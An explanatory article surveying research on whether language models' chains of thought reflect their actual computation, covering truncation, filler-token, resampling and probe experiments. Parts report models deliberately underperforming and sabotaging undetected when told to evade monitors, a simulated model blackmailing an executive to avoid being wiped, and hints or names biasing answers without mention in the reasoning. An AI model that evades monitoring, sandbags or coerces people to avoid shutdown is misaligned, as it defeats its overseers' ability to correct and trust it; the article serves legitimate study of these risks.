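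More capable models may need the scratchpad for fewer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's "monitorability" is lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its chain of thought, so a readable text can still score badly if it leaves out what the observer is looking for. According to OpenAI, Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When told to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

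The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a stronger description from the model's documentation, "a substantial decrease". But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. METR's experiments would lead one to expect this. OpenAI also says most of its evidence comes from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade the monitors.

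Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all. A model that can do more computation between one written word and the next will need a chain of thought for fewer tasks.

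### Cutting the text short

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model needs its chain of thought. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write a chain of thought for each question, then made shortened versions by cutting the chain after each sentence. They put each version back into the prompt and forced the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all four, it didn't need the other three to reach that answer.

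The results varied greatly between tasks. The score in the table is roughly the proportion of forced answers that differed from the model's final answer, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text.

| Task | Score | Accuracy without a chain of thought | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
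| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

On the science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer however much of its chain of thought the researchers removed, but on the algebra problems its answer often depended on the last sentences. Surprisingly, on LogiQA the text changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so a chain of thought can evidently affect the answer without helping much.

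Lanham and colleagues also added mistakes to the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case, the content of the sentence affected the answer. The eight tasks ranked in almost the same order whether the researchers added mistakes or cut the text.

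A model may get a low score, and so look unfaithful, only because it can already do the task without writing out its reasoning. Someone who knows that 12 times 12 is 144 will say so whether or not you let her finish writing out the multiplication, and her working may still be a good account of why the answer is right. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answers after writing a chain of thought more often than the much larger one did. On addition problems, models relied on the text less when the sums were easier. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a later paper that re-examined the measure, raises the same concern.

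Researchers can use forced answering to test whether the recheck announced by "Wait, let me check that again" changes a model's answer. They force an answer just before that sentence and another after the recheck. If both answers are 42, the recheck probably didn't change the answer. This doesn't show that the model had already settled on 42, because the demand for an immediate answer might itself have produced one. A later section compares forced answers with measurements taken inside the model.

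### Replacing the text with something else

Cutting a text removes both its content and the space it takes up. Space can matter because a language model performs a computation at every token, so extra tokens allow more computation even if they contain nothing useful. Researchers can separate the effects of content and space by replacing the text instead. The table shows what to expect in the simplest cases.

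| Change to the text | If it works by its content | If it works by taking up space | If it does no work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | answers get worse | answers get worse | no change |
| Replace it with dots | answers get worse | no change | no change |
| Put a mistake in it | answers change | no change | no change |

No single row distinguishes all three possibilities, but two tests together would, one that removes the text and one that replaces it with dots. Real texts can also combine these possibilities, with some sentences carrying results and others only providing space.

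The paraphrase test mentioned earlier checks whether the exact wording carries hidden information. Lanham and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the beginnings of chains of thought without seeing the questions. The original model then continued from the paraphrase. Its accuracy stayed about the same on almost all the tasks, so the paraphrase kept whatever had helped the model.

Another experiment replaced entire chains of thought with dots, up to the length of the longest chain for each question. The dots gave no improvement over answering immediately, and on some tasks they made accuracy slightly worse. A real chain of thought raised accuracy on the algebra problems by 15 percentage points, and this gain must therefore have come from something other than the extra length.

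This is not true of every model. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a very small model to decide whether a list of two-digit numbers contains three whose first digits add up to a multiple of 10 and whose second digits do too. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. With dots before the answer, the model learned to do this perfectly, but without them its accuracy remained low even after five times as much training. The training had to include chains of thought that split the problem into separate sums. Chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach the model to use the dots, because dots let a model do more calculations in parallel but give it nowhere to write down a result for use in the next step.

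Some large models now benefit from dots without any such training. When Brauer and colleagues put dots between the question and the answer, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% on chains of simple equations and from 54% to 72% on questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Counting or reciting the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled versions worked less well, so the choice of filler has some effect. Dots placed before the question didn't help, presumably because the model can't start working on a question before it appears.

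The comparison was with immediate answers, so these figures don't show how much of the benefit of a normal chain of thought comes from space. They do show that a model can carry out useful intermediate steps while writing text that gives no evidence of what those steps are. A polite sentence or a repetition of the question could also be text of this kind. However, Brauer and colleagues recovered many of the intermediate results from inside the models, so other evidence may be available when the text is uninformative.

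### Reasoning that belongs to a different problem

It is hard to tell whether every step in an English chain of thought is correct. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on mazes. A standard search program, A*, solved each maze and logged the squares it considered. The models learned to write a similar log, followed by the path. The logs follow strict rules, so a program can check whether each one is valid.

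The researchers then swapped the logs between mazes, so that each correct path followed an unrelated log. Models trained on these examples performed about as well as models trained on the correct logs, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Models trained on correct logs also sometimes found the right path after writing an invalid log. Reinforcement learning made their paths more accurate without making their logs more valid.

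*Position* (2025), a paper about the same kind of experiment, suggests that the benefit may come from a consistent pattern in the training data, whatever the pattern means. Extra space for computation might also contribute. A text that looks like a search through a maze can help produce the right path without recording a search of that maze.

The maze result is consistent with the one about Huhulians. Training on mismatched logs gave the model no incentive to use their content, whereas human writing contains many arguments whose conclusions depend on their premises. Swapping the logs during training shows what a small model doesn't need. To find out whether a particular large model uses the content of its text, researchers have to change that model's text and see what happens.

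### A sentence borrowed from another model

Some image generators write a plan before they draw, and developers report that this improves the pictures. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) tested what the plan contributes by replacing it while keeping everything else the same, including the random seed.

Their main test used prompts that describe something without naming it. One asked for a bird that embodies French heritage, presumably a rooster, but the plan written by the image generator, BAGEL, described a spaniel in a palace. A vision model scored each picture from 0 to 2. Without a plan, the average was 0.87. BAGEL's own plans, which averaged 131 words, raised it by 0.40, while photographic advice of about the same length, with no information about the subject, lowered it by 0.05. The researchers then replaced the plan with a sentence of about 30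 words from Qwen3-8B, a language model that had seen the prompt but had no connection to the generator. The sentence named the subject and added a few identifying details. The pictures scored as well as those from BAGEL's own plans, though the margin of error allowed for a difference of 0.04 in either direction.

The benefit came mostly from specifying what to draw. When BAGEL generated only a name for the subject, a correct name raised the score by 0.33 and a wrong one by 0.05. On prompts that BAGEL already drew well, its plans brought no improvement.

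Another generator in the study processed only the first 77 tokens of its instructions, and most of the plans written for it were longer. When Xu and colleagues cut off the excess text, 272 of 286 pictures were byte-for-byte identical to the originals. A person reading one of those plans could not have told from the wording where it stopped affecting the picture.

The word "plan" suggests that its writer has decided what to do next. Here an outsider's sentence worked equally well, so the text affected the image by describing its subject, regardless of who wrote it. This may not be true of language models, because a language model continues from its own text and can use one step to work out the next, whereas an image generator passes its text to a component trained on captions. Xu and colleagues also measured only how much a plan helped once it had been written. Writing it might still take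 reasoning, such as working out that the bird is a rooster.

### Whether to call it reasoning

The names people give these texts suggest an answer before anyone has run a test. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, observe that "reasoning" and "chain of thought" have a narrow technical sense, text produced before an answer, as well as their familiar human one. The 2022 paper that popularised "chain of thought" left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title was "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". LaCroix and colleagues object that such double meanings let people benefit from the human sense of a word and retreat to the technical one when challenged. They don't claim that everyone who does this means to deceive.

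*Position* argues that researchers should stop calling these texts reasoning or thinking. Valmeekam and colleagues compare readers who find significance in "aha" or "let me think" to people looking at a Rorschach inkblot. The comparison suits the maze logs better than the algebra. When a model reads 20% instead of 24% and arrives at 6% instead of 7.2%, its text carries a premise through to a conclusion, which is one thing reasoning does. It seems fair to call that reasoning even if nobody meant anything by it. But it would be a mistake to call every sentence in the text reasoning, or to assume that the text mentions everything that affected the answer.

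Many researchers seem to make that assumption. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model, as did 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI. A doctor who relies on a chain of thought to explain a diagnosis could check every sentence in it and still miss an influence that it leaves out, such as a colleague's guess in the patient's notes.

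## Experiments that resample a sentence and measure what follows

When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in a model's working, the model carried the wrong figure through to its conclusion. But the 20% came from the researchers, and the model might never have written it. Resampling avoids this problem. Researchers go back to the point just before a sentence and let the model continue from there many times. The continuations differ because the model draws each token partly at random. Researchers then compare what happens when the model writes that sentence with what happens when it writes something else.

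Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, asked a model how many bits (binary digits) the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model multiplied five by four and got 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The model wrote "Wait, is that always the case?", replied that it probably was, and repeated that the answer was 20. Two sentences later it suggested converting the number to decimal. This gave 419,430, which is between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it needs 19 bits.

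A reader would probably guess that the suggestion to convert the number mattered and that the "Wait" did not. Resampling can test such guesses.

### How the measurement works

Bogdan and colleagues divide a chain of thought into sentences. For each sentence, they do the following:

1. They keep everything before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times, so that it writes something new in the sentence's place. This is the "without" batch.
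2. They keep the sentence as well and let the model continue another 100 times. This is the "with" batch.
3. They drop any continuation from the "without" batch whose new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. They compare the final answers in the two batches.

The filtering in step 3 is necessary because resampling often produces a sentence with the same meaning. When Bogdan and colleagues resampled the suggestion to convert 66666 to decimal, one replacement was "Let me try converting the number to decimal first". A continuation that begins this way is little evidence of what would happen without the suggestion. To compare meanings, the researchers use a small model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. They count two sentences as different if the similarity of their lists is below 0.8, where 1 is the maximum.

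The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

importance(S) = Σ P(a) × ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

P(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when a different sentence replaces S, and Q(a) is the share when S stays. The sum over every answer is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more.

Suppose the only answers are 19 and 20. Without the sentence, 30% of continuations end in 19 and 70% in 20. With it, 80% end in 19 and 20% in 20. The importance is then

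0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ −0.29 + 0.88 ≈ 0.58

in units called nats. If the sentence had left the split at 30/70, both logarithms would be 0, and so would the importance.

A high score doesn't mean that a sentence helped. A sentence that did the reverse, taking the split from 80/20 to 30/70, would score about 0.53. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* criticises the measure for this, and because the score also rises when probability only moves from one wrong answer to another. It proposes measuring the change in the probability of one chosen answer instead, and calls this the sentence's "advantage".

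### Which kinds of sentence change the answer

Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family and ten difficult mathematics questions. They chose questions that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, so that its answers varied enough for a sentence to shift them. For each question they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, 20 in all, averaging 144 sentences each. Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled the sentences by function.

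| Label | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | restates the question | "I need to find the area of a circle with radius 5 cm." |
| Plan generation | proposes what to do next | "Let me compute each term" |
| Fact retrieval | recalls a fact or formula | "Each digit represents a power of 16." |
| Active computation | calculates | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
| Uncertainty management | expresses doubt or goes back | "Wait, is that always the case?" |
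| Result consolidation | gathers results | "That's five digits in total." |
| Self-checking | verifies an earlier step | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| Final answer emission | gives the answer | "Therefore, the answer is" |

Planning and uncertainty management sentences had the highest counterfactual importance of the common types. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but scored lower. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model with the same questions.

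Forced answering, the method Lanham and colleagues used, gave a different ranking. When Bogdan and colleagues forced 100 answers after each sentence, calculations ranked highest. A calculation changes what the model would answer if it had to stop there. But once the model has written a plan to convert 66666 to decimal, it will almost certainly do the multiplications, so plans rank higher when the model can continue.

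The suggestion to convert the number had the highest counterfactual importance in the model's chain of thought. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell over the preceding seven sentences, including "Wait, is that always the case?", then rose sharply once the model wrote the suggestion. Forced answering did not detect this because the model had not yet calculated anything. In one of the alternatives sampled at this point, the model noted that 6 in binary is 0110, which explains the mistake, but it still reached a wrong answer.

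*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) also uses forced answers. Its test slightly changes the numbers in a step or in the text before it, forces the model to answer, and labels the step "decorative" if it has little effect on that answer. A plan that contains no numbers could easily look decorative on this test even if it determines which calculation the model does next.

A sentence like "Wait, let me check that again" could fit more than one label. In the chain of thought about 66666, GPT-4o labelled "Let me check that" as uncertainty management and "Wait, let me check my calculations again" as self-checking. Uncertainty management has high average importance and self-checking has low, so we can't infer much from a label's average about the effect of one particular "wait".

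### Checks that read alike

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives an example of this problem. While solving a geometry question, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The researchers let the model continue 50 times from each step. The earlier sentence did not change the probability of the final answer. The later one led the model to a wrong sign in the coordinates and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

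Few steps clearly changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. In answers from the smallest model tested, with its extended reasoning switched off, only about 2% did. Language models did poorly at picking out these steps from the text. Training them for the task helped a good deal with wrong answers but not much with correct ones. People would probably also find it hard to pick out the important steps in a correct solution, though the study tested only language models.

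How much each kind of sentence matters also varies between models. When the same small model used extended reasoning and reached a correct answer, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were among the steps that most often made a difference. Bogdan and colleagues used other models and another measure, so this result doesn't quite contradict theirs, but it is a reason not to assume their ranking holds generally.

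Resampling can also show whether a sentence that announces a check leads to one. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a later sentence appears with and without an earlier one, rather than comparing final answers. In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s are needed to number the pages of a 488-page book. It counted 187 fours and 98 eights, then wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would later go through its steps again. Near the end, the model wrote that it would check the hundreds place for 4s "just to be thorough", which raised by 0.43 the probability that it would later write a sentence confirming the count.

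These sentences did what people ordinarily use such words to do, but the answer, 89, was still wrong. The model had correctly counted 89 fours in the hundreds place. Its error was in the units place, which its check did not cover. It had counted 48 fours there instead of 49, so the difference should have been 90.

### Comparison with attention inside the model

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two measures based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next computation. Many small components called heads compute attention. Some of them, which the researchers call "receiver heads", concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have more influence on later sentences according to resampling, but the average correlation was only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement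 and 0 none.

For the other measure, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. The results correlated with those from resampling at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and resampling is itself noisy. The agreement is still modest, so attention alone is not enough to decide whether a particular sentence mattered. Blocking attention also creates a condition that never occurs when the model is used normally.

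The measures differ on self-checking sentences, which received a lot of attention from later text but had little effect on final answers. In the problem about 66666, the blocking experiment linked the decimal value 419,430 to "Wait, let me check my calculations again" and to the later remark that the value seemed correct. The model repeated the conversion and got the same number. Self-checking may often shape the text that follows without changing the final answer.

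### When a removed idea comes back

Removing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea, which may reappear a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure this tendency, which they call resilience. They replace a sentence, look through the new continuation for one that means much the same, and resample again from there, repeating this until the idea no longer returns. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds in which it returns.

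The researchers then calculate importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears. They call this "counterfactual++" importance.

One experiment applies the method to a simulated case of blackmail, adapted from work by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. The prompt identifies the model as Alex, an AI system with access to a company's email. According to the emails, Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at five o'clock. The time in the scenario is 4:53. In some runs, the model generates a threat to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

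The reasoning before such a threat often contains sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A sentence like this conventionally gives a reason for what follows, so a reader would naturally take it to explain the blackmail. Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought from each of four open models, all leading to blackmail, and resampled every sentence 100 times.

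Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every kind of sentence. On the stricter measure, planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten him, scored much higher than sentences about self-preservation, which scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. A change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 53% would score about 0.002, and two batches of 100 continuations from the same point would often differ by more than that. Sentences about self-preservation also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds.

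The score for planning is high partly because of how it is measured. A continuation that never proposes threatening Kyle will seldom end in a threat, so a comparison of continuations with and without such proposals will almost certainly show a large difference. Nothing similar explains the low score for self-preservation. If anything, the labelling should have raised it, because the researchers counted a plan that emphasised survival as self-preservation. Inserting self-preservation sentences elsewhere in the reasoning also barely changed the rate of blackmail.

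Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences are rationalisations rather than causes. They call the result a null finding that doesn't settle whether self-preservation influences current models. The prompt instructs the model to consider what its situation "implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals", so some of the sentences about survival may be replies to that instruction.

### Replacements from the model and from outside

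Many experiments on chains of thought insert sentences that the researchers wrote themselves. Macar and colleagues call an edit "off-policy" if the model would be unlikely to write it at that point, and "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have written it there. To make an on-policy edit, they have the model continue many times from the same point and choose a sentence with the meaning they want, such as doubt about the plan or concern about ethics.

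Edits that used handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, or sentences the same model had written in other contexts mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate. On-policy sentences often changed it substantially, and for some kinds of sentence the rate fell by as much as 100%. Results were similar in a scenario where the model might report Kyle's conduct to others.

In one published example, the model was writing about how only Kyle could start the wipe. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model kept writing about Kyle's keycard as if the sentence weren't there. In slides for a 2026 conference, Macar and colleagues propose that text the model didn't generate triggers its tendency to correct errors, so it ignores or overwrites the insertion. If this is right, an experimenter who inserts a handwritten doubt and sees no change could wrongly conclude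 that doubts have no effect on the model.

The difference was smaller, and partly reversed, when the researchers looked only at the text around an insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model substantially changed its approach after 64.7% of handwritten insertions and 67.4% of on-policy ones. On mathematics problems, the figures were 64.7% and 55.1%. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context. That would fit the result from Lanham and colleagues, in which the model used an altered percentage without correcting it.

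Text from another model can also have a large effect if it contains something useful. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) gave a weaker model part of a stronger model's chain of thought. As little as 20% of it let the weaker model solve problems it could not solve before. A good opening to a proof probably affects what a model writes next more than a vague remark about being unsure does.

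### Moving hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint

In a hint test, a model that gives the hinted answer without mentioning the hint may still have reached it through its written reasoning. Macar and colleagues tested this on the same 14-billion-parameter model, using 40 multiple-choice questions selected because a hint made a particular wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first sentence of that reasoning, and let it finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on to the end.

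Even with the hint removed, the hinted answer became more common as the transplanted text grew longer, which would be unlikely if the reasoning had little effect on the answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The model also didn't immediately go back and correct the reasoning, as it might have done if the hint had produced an obviously bad argument.

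Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". At each step the model could recall one fact or another, describe the evidence in different ways, or reconsider, and the hint slightly shifts these choices, so someone looking for a lie in the text might find none. This conclusion applies to the kind of case the researchers selected, in which a hint had worked and the model hadn't mentioned it.

The hint also changed how often the model chose to reconsider. "Wait" appeared 30% less often across all the collected chains of thought when the prompt contained a hint. Someone reading the text can't notice a "Wait" that the model would have written without the hint.

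*Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports a related experiment in which the hint stayed in the prompt. A small model judged whether people had behaved badly in situations they described. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. With a hint, only 15% did. In the paper's example, the answer was almost certain from the start. This is compatible with nudged reasoning, because while the hint is there, the model will probably reach the hinted answer whichever sentence it writes next, so no sentence seems to matter. Removing the hint shows how much of its influence has passed into the text.

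### Reasons in the assessment of a résumé

In a similar test, Macar and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, and changed only the name on each to suggest a Black or white woman or man.

Resampling every sentence in a 144-sentence chain of thought 100 times requires about 14,400 continuations, so Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works. For the résumés, they generated 500 chains of thought for each version and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and calculated how much each group changed the probability of an interview.

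"But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the probability by up to 7.5 percentage points, apparently because it brings up that an interview is a lower bar than a job. Stating that a candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the probability by 5.9 points for one résumé, although most people would count this as an advantage. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the probability by 2.7 points for one candidate, but "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised it for four others. These two sentences express much the same objection, so a reader could not have predicted their different effects from their meaning.

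The sentences also helped to explain differences between candidates. Sentences that favored an interview tended to appear more often when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a white man, though the correlation was weak (0.25). An analysis attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to which kinds of sentence appeared, but the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The model could produce a difference without writing anything false, by mentioning a true fact about one candidate more often than about another. Readers can detect this only by comparing many chains of thought.

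### Sentences without an effect

A sentence can be necessary and still have an advantage of zero. Suppose a model always correctly evaluates a long logical expression, and one step works out the part in brackets. If the model resamples that step, it will work out the brackets again, perhaps in different words, and reach the same answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses an example of this kind to explain that an advantage of zero means the model would have produced an equivalent step anyway, not that it could do without the step.

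Counterfactual importance tries to deal with this by discarding replacements that mean the same thing as the original sentence. When nearly all of them do, few are left to compare, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten. The filter also depends on a somewhat arbitrary similarity threshold. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between original and replacement sentences in their data, so about half of all replacements counted as different regardless of meaning.

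Other sentences have no effect on the answer because they come after it is fixed. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often go from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. The remaining steps leave the probability of the answer unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened chains of thought by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. Bogdan and colleagues left such sentences out of their averages, so those averages cover only the text written while the answer was still open.

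A sentence with little or no effect on the outcome can still help predict it. In the résumé study, "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, which made it the most useful sentence for predicting the decision. Its causal effect was minuscule because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

The sentence "My survival takes precedence" may be a warning sign of blackmail without causing it, just as a patient's complaint that he feels dreadful is a sign of illness but doesn't make him ill. Resampling removes the sentence but keeps the prompt, the emails about the wipe and all the earlier reasoning, so it also keeps whatever state these have produced in the model. If that state leads to both the sentence and the threat, the sentence will score close to zero even though it is a warning sign. Macar and colleagues started from reasoning that ended in blackmail,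 so their scores don't show whether sentences about survival are more common before blackmail than before a polite farewell.

Models do seem to have some internal states that reflect how much a reasoning step will affect later text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that a step's importance was hard to judge from its text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that importance can be read from the model's internal activity during the step, before the model writes any of the text that the step will affect.

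## Evidence from inside the model: probes and circuit tracing

Resampling shows what a model might have written in place of a given sentence, but not what state the model was in at the time, such as whether it already had an answer when it wrote "Wait, let me check that again". To find out, researchers have to examine activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token.

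### Reading information off an activation

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one thing from an activation, such as which of four options the model will eventually choose. In a linear probe, the simplest kind, each option has its own set of weights. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by the corresponding weight, adds the results, and predicts the option with the highest total. Researchers train the probe on activations from many questions, using the model's choices as labels, and then test it on new questions.

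Activations can contain information that is hard to get from the text. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, probes identified the important steps of a mathematical solution with at least 80% accuracy, while a language model judging from the text reached at most 60%.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain a piece of information, but the model may not use it. A detective could work out where a walker has been from the mud on her boots, but the walker doesn't use the mud to find her way. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

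### Answers that the model has before its text shows them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of working out a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought:

- a probe, which used the activations up to that point;
- forced answering, as in Lanham and colleagues' tests;
- a reader, the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash, which saw only the text and named the option the model seemed to have settled on, or replied "N/A" if it couldn't tell.

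DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were tested on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to answer.

A linear probe applied to one token at a time predicted R1's final answer on the recall questions only 32% of the time, when chance was about 28%. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and combines them. It was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the text. The probe is unlikely to have been solving the questions itself, because one this small, trained on a few thousand questions, could hardly have learned 57 subjects. The researchers' evidence for this is that the same kind of probe did no better than chance when trained on random labels. That is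 weaker evidence, because a probe that could solve the questions would also fail if its training labels were random.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could name the answer. For a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B more than 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

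Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how steeply the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise as the text goes on. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% while the reader's rises from 5% to 95%. The slopes differ greatly, which suggests that the text is revealing information the model already had. If both rise from 30% to 70%, the difference in slope is 0.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answers compared with reader |
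|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On hard questions, by contrast, R1's text and internal state clearly change together. GPT-OSS shows the same tendency less clearly. The probes were less accurate on these questions (68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS), perhaps partly because the researchers had trained them only on the recall questions. The probes may therefore have missed some early answers. Forced answering doesn't have this weakness and gave much the same result.

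Some of the gap on easy questions comes from the reader's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told the reader not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned towards an option, but the probe had no such restriction. The model usually chooses the right option on an easy question, so a probe could predict the choice from subject knowledge encoded in the model, even if the model would still have changed its answer on finding a mistake.

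Other results suggest that the answer was often settled early. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence in R1's final answer was at least 90% throughout. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and taking the probe's answer, kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On these questions, most of the text had little or no causal role in getting the answer right, though some of it may have helped in ways that a multiple-choice score doesn't measure.

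### Changes of mind in the text and in the activations

Boppana and colleagues also used Gemini to mark every step in R1's responses that contained backtracking, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration. "Wait, let me check that again" would probably count if the text after it cast doubt on earlier work. These steps made up 2.0% of the text in the responses with consistently high confidence and 4.5% in the rest.

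According to the paper's abstract, such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the model's internal confidence shifts a lot. The figures don't support a claim that strong. Together with the overall rate of 3.8%, they imply that about one in seven of these steps came from a response in which the probe's confidence never dropped below 90%. Confidence could also be below 90% without shifting much. The figures do show that "wait" is some evidence of uncertainty, since it is about twice as common per step when the model is less sure.

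The timing is harder to interpret. On recall questions, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as in stretches without one. This pattern disappeared on the hard questions. With GPT-OSS, reconsiderations seemed to come before the jump, and the results changed substantially when the researchers varied the length of the window or the size of jump they counted. So a reader can't assume that the model's leading answer changed just before or just after it wrote "wait".

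Sometimes the text and the probe do change together. When R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, it at first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and the text and the probe both switched to another option.

### Whether a performance needs an audience

Boppana and colleagues explain these results with Grice's theory of conversation. Grice thought that people in conversation normally try to give as much information as the other person needs and no more (Quantity), to say only what they have evidence for (Quality), to be relevant (Relation) and to be clear (Manner). Rewarding a model for right answers tends to favor relevance and evidence but does little for brevity or clarity. This would explain why chains of thought stay on topic and are rarely blatantly false,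 but run on with no indication that the answer is settled. They conclude that reasoning models "are not cooperative speakers".

If a colleague is comparing four hotels aloud, you infer that she hasn't booked one, because she would have told you. That inference depends on her trying to keep you informed. The reader goes wrong by making the same inference from machine-generated text. If nobody is trying to keep the reader informed, a paragraph weighing up option C is poor evidence that the answer is still open.

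"Not cooperative" also suggests someone in a conversation who isn't doing their part, and "performative" and "theater" suggest a show for an audience. But the researchers' measure would come out the same if no one ever read the text. A pilot who reads through a checklist when she is already certain the doors are shut is neither being uncooperative nor putting on a show. Training may have reinforced going over the options because it helps with hard questions, with nothing in the reward to discourage it on easy ones.

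"Performance" would be a better word if readers' approval had helped to select the extra text. That may have happened with R1, given how DeepSeek trained it, but comparing a probe with a reader can't show that it did.

### Tracing a computation

A probe finds one piece of information, whereas circuit tracing is meant to show the way many pieces combine to produce the next token. This is difficult mainly because a single unit, or neuron, in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something people can recognise, such as Texas.

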